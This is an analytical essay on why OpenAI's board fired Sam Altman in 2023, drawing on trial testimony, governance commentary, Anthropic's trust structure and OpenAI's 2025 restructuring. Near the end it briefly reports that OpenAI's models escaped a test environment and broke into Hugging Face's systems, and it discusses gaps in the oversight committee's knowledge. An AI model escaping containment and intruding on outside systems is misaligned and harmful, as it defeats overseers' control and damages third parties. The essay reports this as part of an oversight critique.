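At the trial in May 2026, several witnesses talked about Altman's honesty. Toner testified by video that there was "no one single cause" for the firing, according to Ortutay and O'Brien, and described a pattern involving Altman's "honesty and candor, his resistance of board oversight". McCauley said that the directors "had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", as The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported. Murati testified that Altman had "undermined" her and did not always tell the truth, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Altman rejected these descriptions. The jury rejected Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Altman (Tabios, 2026),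 but the verdict does not settle why the directors fired Altman.

Some of the directors' evidence against Altman was weak. Sutskever admitted that he had relied on Murati's word and had not spoken to several of the people named in the memo, because "it didn't occur to me". He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". The memo may therefore be unfair to Altman. Even if Sutskever was wrong to believe that Altman was lying, that belief was still his reason for wanting Altman out.

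The directors also had an incentive to play down EA, which had a bad reputation after FTX collapsed. But their denials are more credible because people on the other side agreed with them. Lightcap, who was trying to get Altman back, ruled out safety as the reason for the firing three weeks before Toner did.

D'Angelo also doesn't fit the EA theory. He voted with the others but didn't belong to the movement, and Sutskever thought D'Angelo had most likely asked for the memo. Sutskever wasn't part of an EA bloc either. He had only "vague knowledge" of Toner's connection to Open Philanthropy, and at one point that autumn he had supported removing her from the board.

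There is also little sign that the directors wanted to halt OpenAI's growth. According to The American Bazaar (2026), OpenAI played McCauley's deposition at the trial to support its argument that the company's leaders had thought massive outside investment was necessary.

### Where belief did matter

The honesty and safety explanations partly overlap, because some of the alleged lies were about safety. Murati testified that Altman had told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip review by an internal safety board. When asked whether he was telling the truth, she said "no", Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Under Threat of Perjury*. Sutskever's memo includes what seems to be the same episode, involving GPT-4 Turbo. Sutskever conceded in his deposition that he did not know whether the model had gone through the review, or whether Altman had opposed it.

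McCauley connected the two more directly. She testified that she increasingly doubted whether the charity was really overseeing the company, at a time when "the stakes [for AI safety] were going to get a lot higher". Sutskever told the court that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", including safe AGI, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). A director who thinks a company may build something catastrophic has more reason to worry about a chief executive whose word she can't trust. The directors' complaint was Altman's behavior, but fear of AI may well have made them less tolerant of it. It is impossible to know whether a board without that fear would have kept him.

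EA also mattered because OpenAI's executives wanted to distance the company from it. In October 2023 Toner published a paper that praised Anthropic's safety practices. Sutskever found this "not far from obviously inappropriate" for an OpenAI director. The Wall Street Journal reported that executives discussed Toner in a Slack channel that included Sutskever, and talked about the need to shed the company's EA associations. Altman approached other directors one by one about replacing her. The New Yorker reported that when the directors compared their conversations with him, some felt he had misrepresented them as supporting her removal. A person familiar with Altman's view told the magazine that he admitted to being "ham-fisted" but denied trying to manipulate anyone.

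This gives Aspan's "supporting role" more substance than she did. Toner's paper and background made Altman and his executives want her off the board, and the way he tried to remove her gave the directors a new reason to distrust him. But the hostility to EA here came from management, so it doesn't show that the directors were carrying out EA's wishes.

The best evidence for the theory is what the directors did after the firing. That weekend they discussed a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. Sutskever, who was "very unhappy" about the idea, recalled that the other directors were much more supportive, Toner most of all. He did not know whether she or Anthropic had approached the other first. The talks ended very quickly because of practical obstacles. He also recalled that executives told the board OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and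 that this would be inconsistent with its mission, to which Toner replied that it would be consistent.

OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, clearly thought such matters useful. She had Sutskever confirm that Karnofsky was married to Daniela Amodei of Anthropic and that Dario Amodei, also of Anthropic, was her brother. The merger talks and Toner's remark show how far Toner put the mission above the company's survival, but they are weaker evidence about the decision to fire the chief executive. After the firing, the directors were about to lose much of the staff, and an established rival with experienced managers was an obvious place to look for help, whatever they thought of EA.

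### The movement's reply, and Roberts's prediction

People in EA disagreed about the crisis as it happened. Some compared it to the Bankman-Fried affair and wanted Toner and McCauley to explain themselves or resign. Others replied that Sutskever had probably started it, and that the directors' duty was to the charity's mission, not the company's valuation.

Toby Ord, a philosopher who helped found the movement, was more concerned about how the directors had lost. Altman had told Bloomberg in June 2023 that the board could fire him and that this was important. "It turns out that they couldn't fire him, and that was bad," Ord told Guest and Meaker. According to DailyAI, he thought much of the power lay with Altman personally, the employees and Microsoft. Kahn had reached a similar conclusion without discussing EA.

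Roberts had called it "a safe bet" that the crisis would make EA even less popular, without saying among whom. He had support in Silicon Valley within weeks. Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, complained that the directors' "religion of 'effective altruism'" could have set back the benefits of AI, as Robison reported. But Khosla had money at stake, and a few angry investors are a poor guide to wider opinion. The effect of OpenAI would also be hard to separate from that of FTX, because a jury had convicted Bankman-Fried only two weeks before the firing. Roberts was probably right about the technology industry, but his prediction is unproven beyond it. OpenAI itself had not fully broken with EA, since Larry Summers, one of the new directors, has said that he believes in effective altruism, according to the Astral Codex Ten passage.

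## The lessons Fortune drew for boards and AI companies

On Monday afternoon, with hundreds of employees threatening to leave, Lila MacLellan asked corporate governance specialists what other boards could learn. *OpenAI made 5 huge governance missteps* (MacLellan, 2023) examined how OpenAI had set up its board and how the directors had handled Altman's firing. It left open whether they were right to fire him, since outsiders knew too little to judge.

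### Five missteps

| Misstep | Expert | The expert's point | Kind of fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| An odd structure | Jason Schloetzer, Georgetown University | A nonprofit suited the strategy, but the pressure to make money may have been too great | Design |
| A small, inexperienced board | Laurie Yoler, Playground Global | Companies do better with a larger board and a mix of experience | Design |
| A chairman left out | Evan Epstein, UC Law San Francisco | "Wait a minute, the chairman didn't know?" | Execution |
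| A Friday afternoon announcement | Jo-Ellen Pozner, Santa Clara University | Employees had no time to absorb the news, and it looked "fishy" | Execution |
| Investors not told | Evan Epstein | Their surprise showed "how little governance this thing has" | Execution |

MacLellan wrote that her experts disagreed about whether OpenAI's structure could ever have worked. She quoted only Schloetzer on that question, and he was torn. He called the nonprofit structure "sensible", but wondered whether the temptation to abandon the original strategy had been too great. Pozner focused more on execution. She thought the directors might have made the right decision and then endangered the mission by handling it badly. For another charity thinking of copying OpenAI, the main question is whether the structure could have worked, because if it was bound to fail, better preparation would only have delayed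 the failure.

Yoler has sat on more than 25 boards, and her advice is sound for most companies. A bigger board with more experienced executives would probably have handled Microsoft and the staff better. But it might never have fired Altman, since Sutskever had waited until departures changed the board's majority.

Leaving out the chairman, Brockman, looks less careless given that he was also OpenAI's president and resigned in protest within hours. Telling him in advance would probably have meant telling Altman. The deeper design flaw was that a senior executive chaired the board that was supposed to supervise the executives.

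The Friday timing of the announcement matters least. Pozner was right that employees needed to talk the decision through, but the directors had no explanation to offer them over the weekend either. A Tuesday announcement with the same vague sentence about candor would hardly have gone better.

### Whom the directors served

MacLellan acknowledged that the board had no obligation to consult investors, but she thought it had lost public support by not informing them. Epstein went further and treated the investors' surprise as evidence of bad governance. Charity law gives the strongest objection to that claim.

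Two law professors and the director of a UCLA center on nonprofits argued on Columbia Law School's blog that the press had focused on "the wrong actor", Altman, instead of the charity and its purposes (Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz, 2024, *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI*). In their view, the directors owed their legal duties to the charity in light of those purposes. Removing Altman was therefore a responsible act if the directors thought they could no longer supervise him well enough to tell whether he was advancing them.

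The operating agreement of the company Microsoft invested in warned investors to view their money "in the spirit of a donation". From this point of view, a board that could dismiss the chief executive without asking investors was working as intended. Secrecy also had a practical advantage, since Microsoft could have prepared its job offer before the announcement if it had known.

The duty to a charity doesn't excuse poor planning, however. Ann Skeet, who directs leadership ethics at the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics, pointed out that nonprofit directors must also manage the organization's assets prudently. OpenAI couldn't do research or deploy anything if most of its staff quit or its funding ran out. The directors didn't have to give Microsoft advance notice, but their duty to the charity required them to plan for how Microsoft and the employees would react.

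*Corporate Governance Lessons from the OpenAI Controversy*, published on the same Columbia blog, CLS Blue Sky Blog, reads almost like a reply to MacLellan's list. The lawyers Michael Peregrine and Robert Louthian and the governance scholar Charles Elson gave eight lessons. The first is that the board, not the chief executive, is legally responsible for the business. The second is that serious doubts about a chief executive's candor can justify dismissal. They warned that a board that reverses itself mainly because of outside pressure will almost always lose credibility, and that other workforces might copy the OpenAI staff revolt, which they called "informal unionization without the actual union".

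Their last lesson was that several groups around OpenAI seemed not to have fully understood how much authority the nonprofit board had. MacLellan called the structure "weird", and it was unusual. But people were shocked in November 2023 partly because they discovered that rules they had accepted years earlier actually applied.

### Money, loyalty and the people who left

On 27 November, Fortune published Skeet's own commentary, *OpenAI's board might have been dysfunctional–but they made the right choice* (Skeet, 2023). Skeet argued that the board had cause to act if it believed Altman was not fulfilling the mission, and she admitted that nobody yet knew how he had misled it. Her argument supports the board's right to fire him, but it cannot establish the headline's claim that firing him was the right choice.

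Skeet thought the outcome showed that employees "may be more profit-oriented" than the board. They had a great deal of money at stake, and Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz likewise thought the staff letter would have meant more if its signers had no financial stake to sell. But employees could also have supported Altman because they liked working for him, or because the directors gave them no reason to do otherwise. Skeet also wrote, mistakenly, that the tender offer would bring OpenAI "much-needed cash", when the money would have gone to the people selling their stakes.

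Skeet criticized both sides. She thought Toner breached a director's duty of loyalty by writing a paper that praised Anthropic, and should have resigned before writing it. This is debatable, because a charity director owes loyalty to the charity's purpose. Criticizing the company's safety practices could serve that purpose, even if it embarrassed the chief executive.

Her complaint about Altman's outside businesses has held up better. She noted that he was working to start two other companies while running OpenAI. Evidence from Musk's lawsuit later showed that Altman held stakes worth more than $2 billion in about nine companies that did business with OpenAI, according to *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a critical review by campaigners.

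Three days before Skeet's commentary, Christiaan Hetzner reported in *OpenAI wants nothing more than to move on from its CEO fiasco* (Hetzner, 2023) that the settlement might not hold the company together. Schloetzer warned of a brain drain, saying employees might now have to "pick one side or the other" between commercial success and the original mission. In the worst case, some of the best employees would follow the example of Dario and Daniela Amodei, who had left in 2020 and started Anthropic.

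Some of them did leave in the following months, including Sutskever and Jan Leike, who had led the project to control superintelligent AI. The Decoder reports that departing researchers warned that OpenAI was putting growth ahead of safety. This fits Schloetzer's idea that people would have to choose. OpenAI kept growing very quickly, so the departures did not "derail" it, as Hetzner had suggested they might. They did hurt its safety research, which a company can neglect for some time without losing customers.

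Hetzner also overstated Microsoft's power when he described OpenAI as being under its "de-facto control". Nadella's job offer had forced the directors to act, as Hetzner said and Toner later confirmed, but being able to defeat the board in an emergency is less than control. Five days after Hetzner's article, Meyer (2023), in *OpenAI's ongoing uncertainty is a gift to the company's rivals*, relayed reports that neither Microsoft nor the venture investors would get seats on the enlarged board. Meyer saw a case for excluding them if one took the dangers of AGI seriously. He also thought it would prolong the tension that had caused the crisis and leave customers wondering whether they had chosen the right company.

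### Kahn's comparison with Anthropic

Kahn ended his 19 November analysis with Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI. He expected the turmoil to make investors examine Anthropic's governance, and called the company a "B Corporation" with a much simpler structure than OpenAI's.

Kahn used the wrong term when he called Anthropic a "B Corporation", which normally means a company that the nonprofit B Lab has certified, whatever its legal form. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a type of company under Delaware law. According to its *Form S-1* (2026), the registration document for its stock market listing, Anthropic must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated public purpose. Kahn had described these duties more or less correctly, and by October 2026 he was writing "Public Benefit Corporation".

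Kahn was most interested in the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic. They hold a special class of stock that lets them appoint directors. Kahn wrote that their share of the board would grow as AI progress reached certain milestones, and that they would have the right to choose a majority within four years. Anthropic's 2023 announcement of the trust, however, tied the milestones to time and fundraising rather than to its AI's capabilities.

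The trust can now choose a majority of the board. In early October 2026, it controlled four of the seven board seats, one of them vacant (loops, *Anthropic's corporate structure*, LessWrong, 2026). The trust's governing agreement was still not public. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a translated Wall Street Journal article, also described the trust as opaque.

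Kahn returned to the subject later that month. In *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust that controls its board* (Kahn, 2026), he listed four trustees:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative and chairs the trust
- Richard Fontaine, who runs the Center for a New American Security
- Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chair
- Christopher Stubbs, the Harvard astrophysicist

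In 2023 Kahn described the trustees as experts in AI safety and national security, but none of these four is known mainly for work on AI safety. He also reported that a fifth trustee, the former judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, had left in August to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. The trust is supposed to be independent of management, but a trustee who may later want a job at the company has a reason to stay on good terms with it.

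Anthropic's listing complicated matters further. Its seven founders together hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, so they can elect the three directors the trust does not choose. 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), citing TechCrunch, also describes a check on the trust. One of the trust's four directors holds a "designated" seat. If the trust fills that seat, or removes its occupant without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can object and put the decision to a vote of employees. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, sits on the committee, according to the Reuters article in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026).

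Without that seat, the trust would choose three directors, the same number as the founders. In a serious dispute, Anthropic's employees could therefore decide whether the trust has a majority, a kind of influence that OpenAI's employees got only by threatening to resign.

Kahn's prediction came true slowly. He reported in 2026 that the trust was "getting new scrutiny" as the listing approached, and that critics thought public shareholders would have little say. A funding round in May had valued Anthropic at $965 billion, so investors do not seem to have been put off. Kahn's claim that the structure was straightforward has held up less well, since Anthropic itself calls it "novel" and it now involves five classes of stock.

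Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026, almost exactly three years after Altman's firing. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*, asked who could say no when commercial pressure conflicted with the company's mission. On paper, a board on which the trust's directors have a majority holds that power. OpenAI's directors had the same formal power, and no trust can stop employees from following a dismissed chief executive to a wealthier company.

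### What OpenAI changed in 2025

OpenAI's first restructuring plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. The attorneys general of Delaware and California objected. In May 2025, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control, and Fortune (2025) quoted Altman telling employees that the decision followed discussions with both offices. The company completed a revised restructuring on 28 October.

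The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls a new public benefit corporation that runs the business. The foundation owns 26% of the shares. Microsoft owns 27%, worth about $135 billion at the time, and has rights to OpenAI's technology until 2032. An independent panel must now verify any claim that OpenAI has achieved AGI, which OpenAI could previously decide alone. Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply cloud computing, but OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of it from Microsoft, as Fortune (2025) reported.

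Microsoft owns slightly more of the company than the charity does, but the charity appoints the directors through a special class of shares. In *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, a Fortune commentary written with Orson Aguilar, Bracy (2026) pointed out that the charity could sell its entire 26% and still control the board. Bracy and Aguilar belong to a coalition that wants regulators to examine OpenAI's planned stock market listing more closely.

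The attorneys general made their approval depend on a long list of conditions. These are the most relevant to the events of 2023, from Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) and California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025):

- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
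- The foundation's safety committee can halt the release of a model, even one that meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds.
- The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, and at least one other foundation director must stay off the company's board.
- The foundation must give California 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control or a change in the company's mission.
- The company must report publicly every year on its progress toward the mission.

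Regulators protected the charity better than Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz had feared they would with depleted budgets. Delaware hired an investment bank and outside lawyers for a review that lasted more than a year, and California can charge the foundation for experts to examine future major changes. The *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) from Not For Private Gain, a campaign that opposed the original plan, called the result "inherently contrary" to the charitable mission but a substantial improvement on that plan.

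OpenAI has corrected some of the faults on MacLellan's list and kept others. Its structure is still odd, now because public officials insisted on it. The foundation's board has grown to 11 people, including two chief executives from finance, David Vélez and Robin Vince. Its chairman, Bret Taylor, is not an OpenAI executive. But these experienced directors have brought new conflicts of interest. Vélez and Vince run companies that are significant OpenAI customers, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), and Taylor's company, Sierra, is an OpenAI partner.

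Nine of the foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board, so most of them would be voting on themselves if the foundation tried to replace the company's directors. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, became the second director to serve only on the foundation's board when he joined in September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline.

The new rules might not have covered the 2023 dispute. The directors said they fired Altman because they couldn't trust him, and OpenAI has not explained publicly what counts as a "safety and security" issue. If a chief executive's honesty does not count, the company's directors could weigh shareholders' interests when deciding whether to keep him. The California agreement also does not address the threat of a mass resignation, which defeated the old board.

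The safety committee's power to delay a model may prove more useful than the power to fire the chief executive, because using it is much less disruptive. Kolter testified in May 2026 that the committee had formally requested delays twice and met no pushback. But part-time directors can only intervene in problems they know about. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI platform. Staff had resumed the tests three days after the models crashed an internal server. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the committee had heard about the earlier failures, or that the foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company.

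The foundation has the money to hire them. Its interests in OpenAI were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, and it gave about $41 million in grants that year, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). A private foundation would generally have to pay out about 5% a year, or more than $8 billion on holdings of that size. This rule doesn't apply to the OpenAI Foundation because it still qualifies as a public charity, for reasons Aprill explains in *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?*

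Beatrice Nolan wrote Fortune's main analysis of the restructuring, *As OpenAI restructures, Microsoft locks in long-term gains* (Nolan, 2025), for Eye on AI while Kahn was traveling. Like Kahn, she was interested in what Microsoft could get out of OpenAI, and she gave a good account of the bargain between the two companies. The technology analyst Zeus Kerravala told her that giving up cloud exclusivity was a "major concession" by Microsoft, but that it got something worth more in return and had been struggling to meet that commitment anyway. Nolan also reported that the foundation would remain in control and that campaigners objected. But two years after the crisis, the coverage still treated the charity's legal duties as secondary to the deal. Nolan called the attorneys general's approval "a regulatory win for OpenAI" and did not mention the mission-only rule or the committee's power to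 halt a release.

The nearly year-long negotiation Nolan described also weakens Hetzner's claim about de facto control. A company that controlled OpenAI would not have needed to bargain for so long or give up its exclusive cloud rights.

During the crisis, Fortune also ran a Reuters article about European Union lawmakers who wanted binding rules for AI companies. Developers now face some binding rules. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI published a safety framework in May 2026 to comply with California's SB 53 and the code of practice under the EU's AI Act, and it risks penalties under the California law if it breaks the framework.
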